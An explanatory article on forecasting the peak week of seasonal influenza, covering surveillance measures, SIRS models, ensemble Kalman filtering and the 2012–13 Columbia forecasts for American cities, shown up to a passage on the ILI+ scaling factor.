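# Forecasting the peak week of influenza in several cities, and how the forecast moves as new data arrive

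## What is a peak-week forecast, and what does "within one week" mean?

A peak-week forecast predicts the week in which influenza in a city, state or country will reach its highest level of the season. Influenza returns to temperate countries every winter, but the peak week varies widely. In the United States, the share of emergency department visits due to influenza peaked in late November in 2022, at the end of December in 2023 and around the start of February in 2025, according to *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season and Composition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Forecasters issue a new forecast every week as surveillance data come in. Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season*, reported doing this for 108 American cities. To their knowledge, these were the first real-time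 forecasts of seasonal influenza with demonstrated accuracy.

Hospitals care about the date because the peak is when they run short of beds. In January 2026, some American hospitals were postponing elective procedures to preserve capacity (Becker's Hospital Review, *Flu admissions dip*, 2026), and Geisinger's hospitals in two Pennsylvania counties were fuller than at any time since COVID-19. An administrator who knew in early December which weeks would be worst could have moved some of those procedures in advance. Health departments can also use the date to plan when to distribute vaccines and antiviral drugs and, in a virulent outbreak, when to close schools, according to Columbia University's *Flu Forecasting Website Posts First Predictions* (2014).

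A vaccinated person needs time to build up antibodies, so Shaman and colleagues thought forecasts would have to come at least five weeks before the peak to persuade people to get vaccinated. They expected forecasts made three weeks or less before the peak to lead mainly to more vigilance and better hygiene.

The peak week is the week with the highest flu activity of the whole season, so nobody can be sure of it until most of the season has passed. A fall in the numbers does not prove that the peak is over. In the winter of 2024–25, emergency department figures stalled or fell for two weeks around the New Year, then climbed to their real peak in the week ending February 1, so a health officer who declared the peak over in early January would have been about a month too early. CDC notes that such lulls are common, partly because people seek care differently over the holidays.

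A year later, the numbers began to fall at the same point in the calendar, and this time the peak had passed, though hardly anyone could tell. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for the week ending December 27, 2025 described activity as still increasing. On January 5, Reuters (2026) quoted a New York physician who expected the peak to be at least another week or two away. A week later, CNN published *CDC says flu activity probably has not peaked amid record-breaking season* (2026). Activity then rose again in the week ending January 24 after three weeks of decline, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026). A second, higher wave was therefore still possible in late January, but none came. By May, Budd (2026) could state in *Influenza Activity in the United States*, a CDC presentation to an immunization conference, that the season had peaked in late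 December.

### Highest level of what?

American surveillance data are reported by numbered epidemic weeks, which run from Sunday to Saturday. The influenza season starts with week 40, around the beginning of October, so week 52 comes before week 1. Some years have a week 53, such as the week ending January 3, 2026, in the *Maine Weekly Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) from Maine DHHS, the state health department. In the 2012–13 city forecasts, however, "week 53" means week 1 of 2013, because Shaman's group kept counting upward past the New Year. This makes it easy to subtract one week from another.

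Several measures can be used to define the peak. The descriptions here follow CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* and, for ILI+, the 2012–13 forecasters. Delays are counted from the Saturday that ends the week.

| Measure | What it is | Who supplies the data | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILI (influenza-like illness) | Share of outpatient visits with fever plus cough or sore throat | About 4,000 outpatient providers | 6 days |
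| Share of tests positive | Share of respiratory specimens in which a laboratory finds influenza virus | About 300 clinical laboratories | 6 days |
| ILI+ | ILI multiplied by the share of tests positive | Forecasters, by calculation | 6 days, the wait for the test results |
| Hospital admissions | Number of new inpatients with laboratory-confirmed influenza | All acute care and critical access hospitals | 4 days for forecasters, 6 in CDC's weekly report |
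| Emergency department share | Share of emergency visits that end in a diagnosis of influenza | About 83% of emergency departments | 4 days for forecasters, 6 in CDC's weekly report |

All of these are preliminary when they first appear, and CDC corrects them as late reports arrive.

Forecasters have favored ILI the longest of the five, but it is the least specific, because rhinoviruses and COVID-19 can also cause a fever and a cough. ILI is also measured as a share of all visits, and the total number of visits changes for reasons unrelated to influenza. Suppose 80 of a clinic's 1,000 weekly visits are for ILI, or 8%. If 200 people put off routine checkups over Christmas, the same 80 visits become 10% of 800, so ILI rises even though no more people are sick. CDC warned of this effect in its report on the last week of December 2025.

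ILI+ tries to exclude illness caused by other viruses by multiplying ILI by the share of tests positive for influenza. Nationally, in the week ending December 27, 2025, ILI was 8.2% and 32.9% of tests were positive, so ILI+ was about 2.7%. The next week, ILI fell by an eighth to 7.2%, but only 24.7% of tests were positive, so ILI+ fell by a third to about 1.8%. Outbreaks start later and look shorter in ILI+ because much of the ILI in early fall comes from other infections. Errors in either the ILI or the test data carry over into ILI+, and both were poor for cities. CDC did not publish ILI for individual cities in 2012, so Shaman and colleagues took city estimates from Google Flu Trends, a since-discontinued service that inferred ILI from search queries, and multiplied them by test results for a whole group of states.

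The peak week can depend on the measure used. Nationally, the differences in 2024–25 were small. CDC puts the peak in week 5 by tests and emergency visits, week 6 by ILI and hospital admissions, and week 7 by deaths. Regional differences could be much larger. In the Pacific Northwest, ILI peaked in week 52 and hospital admissions in week 6, so a forecast of week 52 would have been right for ILI but six weeks early for admissions. In the region of New York and New Jersey, ILI reached the same maximum in weeks 4, 5 and 7, so there was no single peak week to predict.

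Measures of flu activity can also move in opposite directions as data arrive. In the week ending January 3, 2026, ILI and the share of tests positive both fell while hospital admissions rose from 33,301 to 39,945, according to *US respiratory virus activity reaches high levels as flu, RSV spread* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. These figures came from a single CDC report, which therefore contained conflicting evidence about whether the peak had passed.

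A peak-week forecast is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which measure it uses. The 2012–13 city forecasts predicted the peak of ILI+. In CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the latest completed round of the agency's forecasting challenge, the peak is the week with the most confirmed hospital admissions. CDC does not score a place where two weeks tie for the most.

### Lead, ensemble and the predicted week

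A forecast's lead is the number of weeks from when it is made to the peak it predicts. Shaman's group counted from the last week of data, which makes leads look a little longer than they were. Their forecast of December 28, 2012, used data up to Saturday, December 22. A predicted peak in the week of December 23–29 therefore had a lead of one week, although only one day of that week remained when the forecast came out. A lead is zero if the predicted peak is the latest week of data, and negative if it is earlier. In 2012–13, too many forecasts placed the peak in a week that had already passed, and ILI+ kept rising.

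An ensemble, in the 2012–13 work, is a set of 200 runs of one epidemic model, each with different starting values. Every run produces its own epidemic curve with its own peak. The week in which the largest number of runs peak is the predicted week. (Forecasters also use "ensemble" for a combination of several different models, as in many CDC forecasts, so it pays to check which one an author means.)

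A single predicted week doesn't show how widely the runs' peaks are spread. Suppose 180 of the 200 runs for one city peak in week 52, while for another city 60 peak in week 52, 50 in week 1, and the other 90 at scattered times over the rest of January and February. The predicted week is 52 for both cities, but most of the second city's runs peak in other weeks. This is why the 2012–13 forecasters published a probability next to each predicted week, based on how often similar past forecasts had been accurate. Their entry for New York on December 21, 2012, reads "52 (25-99%)". The brackets give a range of probabilities, not weeks, from calibrations on city, regional and national records.

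CDC now asks for more than this. In the 2025–26 challenge, teams that forecast the peak week gave a probability to every week of the season, so a forecaster who thought late December and early February were both plausible could show that. CDC also asked teams to keep submitting after the peak seemed to have passed, if necessary by putting a probability of 1 on the highest week so far. In a winter like 2024–25, doing that in early January would have been a mistake, because the highest week came later.

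### Two uses of "one week"

Shaman and colleagues scored a forecast as accurate if the predicted week fell within one week of the observed ILI+ peak. If ILI+ peaked in week 1, forecasts of week 52, week 1 and week 2 all count as accurate. A forecast of week 3 counts as inaccurate, the same as a forecast of week 10.

Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2012) used the same margin to compare each city's new prediction with the previous week's in *Week 50 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, one of the bulletins the group issued that winter. The predicted peak had moved from week 51 to week 52 for New York, and from week 50 to week 51 for Memphis. They described all such changes as within the "margin of error" of one week either way. They could not yet compare the predictions with the outcome, because the outbreaks were still going on.

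A forecast can change by no more than one week at every update and still miss the actual peak by more than one week. Chicago's predicted peak stayed at week 49 or 50 through four successive forecasts, but ILI+ there peaked in week 1. Small changes can also add up. If a forecaster says every Friday that the peak will come next week, the predicted peak moves one week at a time and is eight weeks later after eight updates. Conversely, a prediction that changes by three weeks in a single update may now be correct.

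The one-week margin has a fixed width, whatever the chance that the peak lies inside it, so neither use of "one week" is a confidence interval. A 95% interval is built to contain the truth 95% of the time, so it gets wider when the forecaster knows less. In that same bulletin Shaman and colleagues gave Atlanta's predicted week a confidence of 80–99% and Seattle's 0–55%, but the margin was one week either way for both. "Margin of error" was an unfortunate phrase for it, because readers of opinion polls will take it to mean a confidence interval.

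### What a blind guess would score

Some forecasts will be accurate within one week by luck, because the tolerance covers three weeks. Suppose the peak is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 weeks from week 48 to week 10, and someone guesses week 3 every year without looking at any data. The guess is accurate within one week if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4, which happens 3 times in 15, or 20% of the time. Guessing week 48 or week 10 would succeed only 2 times in 15, about 13%, because only one adjacent week is in the range. If the guess had to match the exact week, week 3 would be right 1 time in 15, under 7%, so the tolerance triples its success rate.

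The blind score also improves as the winter goes on. By late January, many of the 15 weeks can no longer be the peak because a later week has already had more flu activity. If six consecutive, equally likely weeks remain, a guess other than the first or last is within one week of the peak half the time. A forecaster should therefore get credit only for the rise in accuracy beyond the rise in the blind score.

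Most real peaks fall between December and February, so a guess placed in the weeks when peaks are most common should beat 20%. But those weeks change over time. Of the 22 seasons before the COVID-19 pandemic that Budd counted, only five peaked in November or December, whereas three of the five since then have peaked in December. A guess of early February every year, based on the older record, would have missed all three.

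Shaman and colleagues compared their 2012–13 forecasts with predictions drawn at random from the outcomes of past seasons, a harder standard than the blind guess. One version of these predictions used only the past outcomes consistent with how far the current outbreak had already progressed.

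## How does one more week of data change the predicted peak?

The predicted peak moves mostly in response to the gap between the new figure and the model's projection for that week. The change since the previous week matters much less. If ILI+ rises by 20% when the model projected a 50% rise, the predicted peak usually moves earlier, even though influenza is still rising.

Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck designed a system that makes this comparison every week, and their group used it for the city forecasts of 2012–13. On December 21, 2012, the group corrected its 200 simulated epidemics for a city with data through week 50. The model then ran each one forward seven days, producing 200 predictions of new infections in week 51. On December 28, CDC published the test results for week 51, so the group could calculate ILI+ and multiply it by a scaling factor to estimate new infections in the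 whole population. The ensemble adjustment Kalman filter shifted the 200 runs toward that estimate and also adjusted unobserved quantities, such as the number of people still susceptible. The group then ran the corrected epidemics to the end of the season without further data, and the week in which the most runs peaked became the forecast. The next Friday's cycle started from the same corrected runs.

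The result depends partly on the runs' random starting values, so Shaman and colleagues repeated the process many times. For each city, they combined 25 sets of starting values with six start dates between weeks 32 and 42, which gave 150 ensembles and 30,000 runs. The 150 predicted peak weeks often agreed, but in many cases they did not.

### The model, and why an epidemic peaks

Each run follows a susceptible–infectious–recovered–susceptible (SIRS) model. People catch influenza, recover with immunity, and become susceptible again some years later. Pei and Shaman (2017), in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks*, give the equations as:

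dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − βIS/N − α

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D + α

S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people and N the whole population, which the city forecasts set at 100,000. Everyone else, N − S − I, is immune. Immunity lasts L years on average and an infection lasts D days. The term βIS/N is the rate of new infections, because each infectious person makes β potentially infecting contacts a day and a share S/N of those are with someone susceptible. The term α is the rate at which travelers bring in infections, one every ten days.

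The basic reproductive number, R0 = βD, is how many people one case would infect if everybody were susceptible. In this model it depends on humidity, because influenza survives and spreads better in dry air:

R0(t) = R0min + (R0max − R0min) × e^(−180q(t))

q is specific humidity, in kilograms of water vapor per kilogram of air. If R0min is 1.0 and R0max is 2.5, R0 is about 1.9 on a dry winter day (3 grams per kilogram) and about 1.2 on a humid one (12 grams). The 2012–13 forecasts set q to each city's 1979–2011 average for that day of the year, so a cold snap in December had no effect on them.

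Humidity data improve peak-week forecasts slightly. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017), in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, tested them on 95 cities over ten seasons. Including humidity made 3.8% more peak-week forecasts accurate at leads of one to four weeks, and long-run average humidity generally worked better than observed humidity. In December 2012, Shaman and colleagues also got generally similar predictions when they left humidity out.

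The peak comes from the second equation. If travelers are ignored, it becomes

dI/dt = (I/D) × (R0 × S/N − 1)

The effective reproductive number, R0 × S/N, is the average number of people that one case infects at a given point in the outbreak. The number of infectious people grows while R0 × S/N is above 1 and shrinks once it is below 1, so the outbreak peaks when the susceptible share, S/N, has fallen to 1/R0. Half the population is still susceptible at the peak if R0 is 2, compared with 62.5% if R0 is 1.6, so growth stops after fewer infections when R0 is lower.

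ILI+ tracks new infections, which peak slightly before the number of infectious people (I) does. New infections depend on I multiplied by the number of susceptible people (S). When I peaks, S is still falling, so their product is already falling too. If R0 is constant, new infections peak when S = N/R0 + I. *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications* (2024) notes that the exact formula for the time at which I peaks is an integral with no closed form. A forecaster has to approximate it or run the equations forward to find the peak.

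### Correcting the runs

Suppose the 200 runs project an average of 2,000 new infections per 100,000 people for the latest week, with a standard deviation (SD) of 400. Scaled ILI+ then comes in at 2,600, with an assumed SD of 300 for its error. The Kalman filter takes a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the observation, K, depends on their variances (the squares of the SDs):

K = 400² / (400² + 300²) = 160,000 / 250,000 = 0.64

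Corrected mean = 2,000 + 0.64 × (2,600 − 2,000) = 2,384

Corrected SD = 400 × √(1 − 0.64) = 240

The "ensemble adjustment" version of the filter updates every run by a fixed rule. It moves the center of the ensemble from 2,000 infections to 2,384 and multiplies each run's distance from the center by 0.6. A run that had 2,400 infections now has 2,624, and one that had 1,600 now has 2,144.

The number of susceptible people is not observed, so the filter adjusts it using its relationship with infections across the 200 runs. Runs with more susceptible people tend to have more infections, because the virus spreads faster in them. Suppose each extra infection goes with 5 extra susceptible people. This slope is the covariance of susceptibles and infections divided by the variance of infections. The filter changes each run's susceptibles by 5 times the change in its infections, so a rise of 384 in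 average infections raises average susceptibles by 5 × 384 = 1,920. The filter corrects R0max, R0min, D and L in the same way, each with its own slope, and recomputes all the slopes from the ensemble every week.

Forecasters assume a value for the SD of the observation, and that value considerably affects the size of a single correction. Pei and Shaman set the variance at 100,000 plus one-fifth of the square of the average of the previous three weeks. If those weeks averaged 1,500 infections, the SD would be about 740 instead of 300, K would fall to 0.23, and the same observation would raise the mean by 135 instead of 384. The choice seems to matter less over many forecasts. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale*, a study of state and county forecasts, found that the scaling factor was the most critical setting and that the assumed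 observation error was not critical.

### How far the peak moves

A larger estimate of current infections moves the predicted peak earlier, because the susceptible population is used up faster, while a larger estimate of susceptible people moves it later, because more people must be infected before S falls to N/R0.

The table follows one run of the equations above, starting with 55,000 susceptible people. The run uses an infectious period of four days and a constant R0, and it leaves out travelers and loss of immunity. The last row shows an observation of 1,400, which is as far below the projection as 2,600 is above it.

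| Case | New infections per week | Susceptible people | R0 | Days until new infections peak | Weekly rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2,000 | 55,000 | 2.0 | 12 | 2,300 |
| Observation 2,600, only infections corrected | 2,384 | 55,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 2,600 |
| Observation 2,600, susceptibles corrected too | 2,384 | 56,920 | 2.0 | 14 | 2,900 |
| The same, with R0 also raised | 2,384 | 56,920 | 2.1 | 17 | 3,500 |
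| Observation 1,400, infections and susceptibles corrected | 1,616 | 53,080 | 2.0 | 9 | 1,700 |

If the filter corrected only the infections, a week of surprisingly high data would move the predicted peak two days earlier. Because it also corrects the susceptibles, the peak moves nearly two days later. The peak's height changes much more than its date, rising by over a quarter.

The predicted peak week may not change. In every row except the one with an R0 of 2.1, the second epidemic week after the data end (days 8 to 14) has the most infections. In the third row, its total is less than 1% higher than the following week's, so a small further change would move the predicted peak one week later.

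The city's forecast moves more abruptly than any single run. Suppose 70 of 200 runs peak in week 52, 65 in week 1 and the rest at other times. If three runs move from week 52 to week 1, the forecast moves by a whole week, though the other 197 runs have not changed. But every run can shift by a day or two without changing the forecast.

### Why the runs draw together, and the danger in it

Each correction reduces the spread of the runs, because the filter treats every observation as new information. In the example, the SD fell from 400 to 240. If the model did not widen it again and the observation error stayed at 300, the next three weeks of data would reduce it to 187, 159 and 140. The weight on each new observation would also fall, from 64% in the first week to 39%, 28% and 22%.

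As the runs converge, the filter gives each new observation less weight. Forecasters want this up to a point, because one odd week should not overturn a forecast based on two months of consistent data. But the filter calculates the spread as if the model were right, and the model is wrong to assume one strain of influenza and a perfectly mixed city. The runs can therefore agree closely and all be wrong. Suppose the SD has shrunk to 50 and an observation is 600 above the projection. K, the weight on the new observation, is then under 3%, and the estimate rises by only 16. If this continues, the runs drift away from the real epidemic while the data that reveal the error have almost no effect. Forecasters call this filter divergence.

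The usual remedy is inflation, which artificially widens the ensemble before each correction. Shaman and colleagues multiplied the variance of new infections by 1.02 every week. For the susceptibles, the infectious people and the parameters, they raised every run's value by 2%, which increases the average as well as the spread. A run with 55,000 susceptible people gains 1,100, more than half the size of the correction in the worked example. On its own, this increase would push the runs toward a later and larger outbreak, and the filter has to correct for it with the next observations.

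Pei and Shaman report that 2% inflation is enough to eliminate filter divergence in this system. If the model's runs did not spread apart by themselves, 2% inflation would only stop the weight on new data from falling below about 2%. Most of the widening must come from the epidemic model itself, in which small differences between runs grow.

How fast errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow depends on the stage of the outbreak. Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019), in *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, simulated 1,000 outbreaks and disturbed the numbers of susceptible and infectious people at different times, typically by 10%. Disturbances made before the peak grew exponentially in the early phase of an outbreak, while those made after it generally stayed about the same size. The runs in an ensemble therefore stop spreading apart on their own just as incidence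 starts to fall fastest. The best amount of extra widening of the ensemble was small early on, almost zero in the four weeks before the predicted peak, and large from the peak onward. Widening it this way improved forecasts of the next one to four weeks, mostly around and after the peak, including in outbreaks not used to choose the settings.

### Other filters

The Kalman filter assumes that the runs' values and the observation errors follow bell curves, and that infections and susceptibles are linearly related. Neither assumption holds exactly in an epidemic. *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza Epidemics* (Yang, Karspeck and Shaman, 2014) compared six filters on the same SIRS model, for 115 cities and seven past seasons. The last column gives the typical distance between the fitted curve and the observed ILI+, in cases per 100,000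 patient visits.

| Filter | What it does with the data | Average error of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adjustment Kalman filter | Shifts 300 runs by a fixed rule | 113 |
| Rank histogram filter | Shifts 300 runs without assuming a bell curve | 118 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | Shifts 300 runs toward the observation plus random noise | 126 |
| Basic particle filter | Gives 10,000 runs more or less weight according to how well they match, and replaces poor ones with variants of good ones | 155 |
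| Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo | Tries many fixed sets of parameters against the whole record | 245 |
| Iterated filtering | Goes through the whole record repeatedly until the parameters settle | 254 |

The two methods at the bottom fit one set of parameters to the entire season, which does not work when the epidemic changes partway through. In 2010–11, cities in Arizona had an outbreak of one strain followed by an outbreak of another, of similar or greater size. Both methods produced a single peak in the trough between the two. The other four could change their parameters during the season, so they produced two peaks, with the particle and rank histogram filters matching the data most closely. They did so by changing parameters such as the infectious period, though the real cause was a change of strain. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimated parameters are true.

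The best fit did not give the best forecasts either. When the predicted peak was one to four weeks ahead, the three particle methods, including the two that fitted worst, were accurate within one week 57% of the time, against 49% for the Kalman-type filters. When the predicted peak was two to six weeks in the past, the Kalman-type filters were more accurate, at 69% against 60%. The widest gap was for predicted peaks one week ahead or one week in the past, where particle Markov chain Monte Carlo reached 70% and the other five methods averaged 47%. Yang and colleagues judged the overall accuracy of the six methods comparable.

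In *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions*, Shaman and Kandula (2015) ran four filters with four versions of the epidemic model, some without loss of immunity and some with a delay between infection and infectiousness. They kept all four versions because none had consistently beaten the others.

Pei and Shaman improved the forecasts by replacing the straight-line assumption with a curve. They made small random changes to the susceptibles in each run, let the model run for a week, and recorded how much the infections changed. The relationship was curved, so they used that curve to correct the susceptibles, and did the same for R0max. In past seasons for 95 cities, this made peak-week forecasts more accurate at leads of more than one week, especially two to six weeks. The method only works when the ensemble is already close to the truth, so they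 kept the Kalman filter and used the curve selectively.

A more basic objection is to changing the number of susceptible people in midseason at all. In the worked example, the correction turned 1,920 people from immune to susceptible overnight, which no epidemic does. Hickmann, Fairchild and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting the 2013–2014 Influenza Season using Wikipedia*, pointed out that the resulting curve may not correspond to any single run of the model, which makes it hard to see where the model itself is wrong. Their own filter used the three latest observations to adjust only the starting values and parameters, then reran the season from the beginning, so every forecast was an epidemic the model could produce. This consistency makes the filter less flexible. Their forecasts did well before the peak of 2013–14 and poorly in the tail, which they attributed to a model with one strain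 and no reinfection. Shaman and Karspeck's filter can compensate for such faults by moving people between groups, and for predicting a date, that flexibility is probably worth the loss of consistency.

### What moves the peak before and after growth slows

Early in an outbreak, the date of the peak depends mainly on the growth rate. Suppose infections must grow 20-fold before the peak, and each infection lasts four days. With an effective reproductive number of 1.30, infections grow at 7.5% a day and the 20-fold rise takes 40 days. With 1.25, it takes 48 days. If R0 is 2, a difference of only 2,500 susceptible people per 100,000 is enough to change the effective reproductive number from 1.30 to 1.25. By contrast, overestimating current infections by 10% moves the predicted peak forward by little more than one day. These figures ignore the slowing of growth near the peak. In simulations by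 Pei and colleagues, how quickly forecast errors grew also depended mainly on the susceptible share and much less on the number infected.

Early data contain little information about the susceptible share on its own. The effective reproductive number is 1.30 if 65% of people are susceptible and R0 is 2, but also if 40% are susceptible and R0 is 3.25. The two outbreaks initially grow at the same rate, but the first has 15,000 infections to go before S reaches N/R0 and the second only about 9,200. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) analyzed this problem mathematically for models without loss of immunity (SIR). They call it a problem of practical identifiability, meaning that noisy data from well before the peak fit many different sets of parameters. Newer models have the same problem. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the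 2025 to 2026 season* warns of strong correlations between its parameters and "considerable hidden uncertainty".

*Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model* describes a forecast of the 2009 influenza pandemic that was at first far too high. At week 15, the model overestimated the initial number of susceptible people and predicted between 230 and 283 million cases in the peak week. At week 18, shortly before the peak, it predicted 1.2 to 1.9 million, which was somewhat too low. From the peak onward, the observed figures fell inside the 95% prediction intervals.

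Each new week of data becomes more informative once growth slows. In the example with two outbreaks, every 1,000 infections reduce the effective reproductive number by 0.02 if R0 is 2 and by about 0.03 if R0 is 3.25, so the curve with the higher R0 bends sooner. Once the bend is large enough to stand out from the noise, forecasters can estimate roughly how many susceptible people are left. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) found that, in SIR models, data up to the peak made the true peak timing on average more than 20 times as probable as before. R0 and the final size of the outbreak remained poorly determined, but a forecaster can get the week right without knowing R0 exactly, as long as the errors in R0 and in the susceptible share offset each other.

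The information therefore arrives late. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate the turning point of a growing epidemic with certainty before it happens, because the possible paths spread apart so fast. Their conclusion is still compatible with a useful probability forecast, particularly for seasonal influenza, where past winters narrow the range of dates from the start.

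Chance also matters at the very beginning of an outbreak, when a few more or fewer infections can shift its start by days. Curran-Sebastian, Pellis and colleagues (2023), in *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions*, showed that once enough people are infected, deterministic equations describe the rest of the outbreak accurately. The Columbia forecasts begin in earnest after that stage, so leaving randomness out of the SIRS equations in the 2012–13 version does little harm.

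After the bend, the same error in the susceptible share moves the predicted peak by days instead of weeks, as in the table of corrections above. Once the runs have passed their peak, the main uncertainty is whether ILI+ will climb again. The SIRS model can produce a second rise within one winter in only a few ways. Drier air can raise R0, or the filter can raise its estimates of R0 or of the susceptibles in response to higher observations. By then the runs are usually close together and the filter gives a new observation little weight, so ILI+ may have to rise for several weeks before the predicted peak moves back into the future.

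## What happened to the forecasts for American cities in the winter of 2012–13?

On December 21, 2012, Jeffrey Shaman's group predicted peak weeks for 12 large American cities. Of the 11 cities with an available observed ILI+ peak, ten had predictions that were three to five weeks too early, and only New York's was accurate within one week. A year later, Shaman and colleagues reported that 63% of their forecasts for 108 cities had been accurate by early January. Both results are correct, but they cover different dates and sets of cities, and the group used a different scaling factor (the multiplier for ILI+) for each.

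The group made its first forecasts on November 30, with data through week 47. It posted its first bulletin, *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* by Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2012), on December 14, then posted a new one each Friday into January. It also sent the forecasts to CDC every week, but did not expect officials to act on them because they were so untested.

The table gives the predictions in those bulletins, all made with a factor of 5. Week 53 is week 1 of 2013, and week 56 is week 4 (January 20–26).

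| City | Nov 30 | Dec 7 | Dec 14 | Dec 21 | Dec 28 | Jan 4 | Jan 11 | Observed ILI+ peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49–50 | 49–50 | 49–50 | 52 |
| Chicago | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 53 |
| New York | 53–54 | 52–53 | 51 | 52 | 51–52 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Miami | 50–51 | 50–51 | 51 | 51 | 51–52 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| St. Louis | 51 | 50 | 50–51 | 51 | 50 | 51 | 50–51 | 54 |
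| Dallas | 49 | 49 | 49–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Houston | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50–51 | 51 | 55 |
| Denver | 51 | 51–52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 53 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 51 | 51–52 | 51–52 | 52 | 51–52 | 53 | 53 | 56 |
| San Francisco | 50–51 | 51 | 51–52 | 52 | 52 | 53 | 53 | 56 |
| Seattle | 51 | 51–52 | 52–53 | 52–53 | 51–52 | 53 | 53–54 | 56 |
| Memphis | 49–50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 51 | 50–51 | not listed |

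Shaman and colleagues say that their forecasts one to three weeks ahead were inaccurate for Memphis, which the 2013 paper's table of major cities omits. The group's records also disagree in places. On December 28, its table put the peak in weeks 51–52 for Los Angeles and Seattle, but its text put it in weeks 52–53, so changes of half a week in the forecasts mean little.

### From November 30 to January 11

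As the group expected, the first forecasts put the influenza peak earlier in the South than in the Northeast and West. Lead times ranged from two weeks for Dallas to six or seven for New York.

By December 14, Shaman and colleagues thought that influenza had reached its peak in Atlanta and Chicago. New York's predicted peak had moved from week 52–53 to week 51. They called this a change of two to three weeks because the predicted time until the peak had shrunk from four or five weeks to two, but one week of that reduction was due to time passing between forecasts.

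On December 21, Shaman and colleagues looked back over four rounds of forecasts and described them as fairly stable, with every change since the previous week inside their one-week margin. The predictions for Miami, Atlanta, Chicago and St. Louis had hardly moved. Most of the others had drifted later by a week or so, and New York's had moved the most, first closer and then farther away. The four predictions that had hardly moved turned out to be at least three weeks too early, and New York was the city the group got right.

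Between November 30 and January 11, the predicted peak moved later in 10 of the 12 cities, but too slowly. These small changes in the same direction were a warning that the forecasts still had further to move. The six additional weeks of data reduced the average error from about four weeks to about three.

In late December, the observed peaks started to move too, because CDC was correcting its test results. Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2012), in *Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, reported that ILI+ in Atlanta had been clearly higher in week 49 than in week 50. After the corrections, it was higher in week 50 than in week 49, and slightly higher still in week 51. They warned that their Atlanta forecasts would miss by more than a week unless the peak shifted back. In Chicago, ILI+ in week 51 was already too high for the peak to have been in week 49.

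On January 4, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013), in *Week 52 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, conceded that their Chicago forecast was inaccurate despite its high stated certainty. They counted Dallas as accurate, since they had predicted week 50 and the highest week so far was week 51. Miami seemed to have peaked in week 50 and St. Louis, "by a smidge", in week 51. But ILI+ later peaked higher in all three cities, in week 2 in Miami and St. Louis and in week 3 in Dallas. Corrections to the test data explain some of the errors. When the group reran its previous forecast with the corrected figures, the predicted week changed in six of the 12 cities.

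By January 11, the group could see that many of its forecasts had put the peak too early. Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013), in *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, thought that the model had become overconfident as its runs converged. They also listed three possible faults in the ILI+ data: the season's influenza might be sending more infected people to the doctor than usual, Google's estimates might be too high, and CDC's test results tended to rise after their first publication. The group could address the first immediately by lowering the scaling factor.

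### What the scaling factor means

ILI+ estimates the share of people seeing a doctor who have influenza. The model needs the share of the whole population that catches influenza in the same week. Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities, connects them:

P(flu | visit) = P(visit | flu) × P(flu) / P(visit)

The left-hand side is ILI+. Solving for P(flu) gives

P(flu) = γ × ILI+, where γ = P(visit) / P(visit | flu)

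γ is the scaling factor. If a strain makes people sicker, more of those infected see a doctor, so P(visit | flu) rises and γ falls. The main strain of 2012–13, an influenza A/H3N2 virus, seemed to be doing this, which is why the group thought that 5 was too high.

Forecasters had little data on either probability, so they chose the factor by trial and error. Shaman and colleagues tried values from 1 to 50 on past seasons and found that anything from 2 to 15 gave good forecasts. They started the winter with 5 because it had given roughly the best predictions on average.

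Taken literally, a factor of 5 is implausible. Suppose that 8,000 of a city's 100,000 people see a doctor in one week, and that 2% of them (160 people) have influenza. A factor of 5 implies that 10% of the city, or 10,000 people, caught influenza that week. Only 1.6% of them saw a doctor, compared with 8% of the whole population, so people with influenza would be five times less likely than average to seek care. Many infections are mild, and ILI+ misses patients who have influenza without a fever, but these facts seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. A factor of 2.5 has the same problem to a lesser degree. The factor is better understood as a setting that makes the model's epidemics the right size than as a measurement of how people behave.

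### Why a factor of 5 brought the peak forward

The factor determines how quickly the number of susceptible people in the model falls. For example, a run might start with 60,000 susceptible people out of 100,000, an infectious period of four days and an effective reproductive number of 1.4, so that infections initially double every week. The weekly ILI+ values so far might add up to 3.2%.

| | Factor 5 | Factor 2.5 |
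|---|---|---|
| People infected so far | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Still susceptible | 44,000 | 52,000 |
| Effective reproductive number now | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Growth in infections per week | 5% | 45% |

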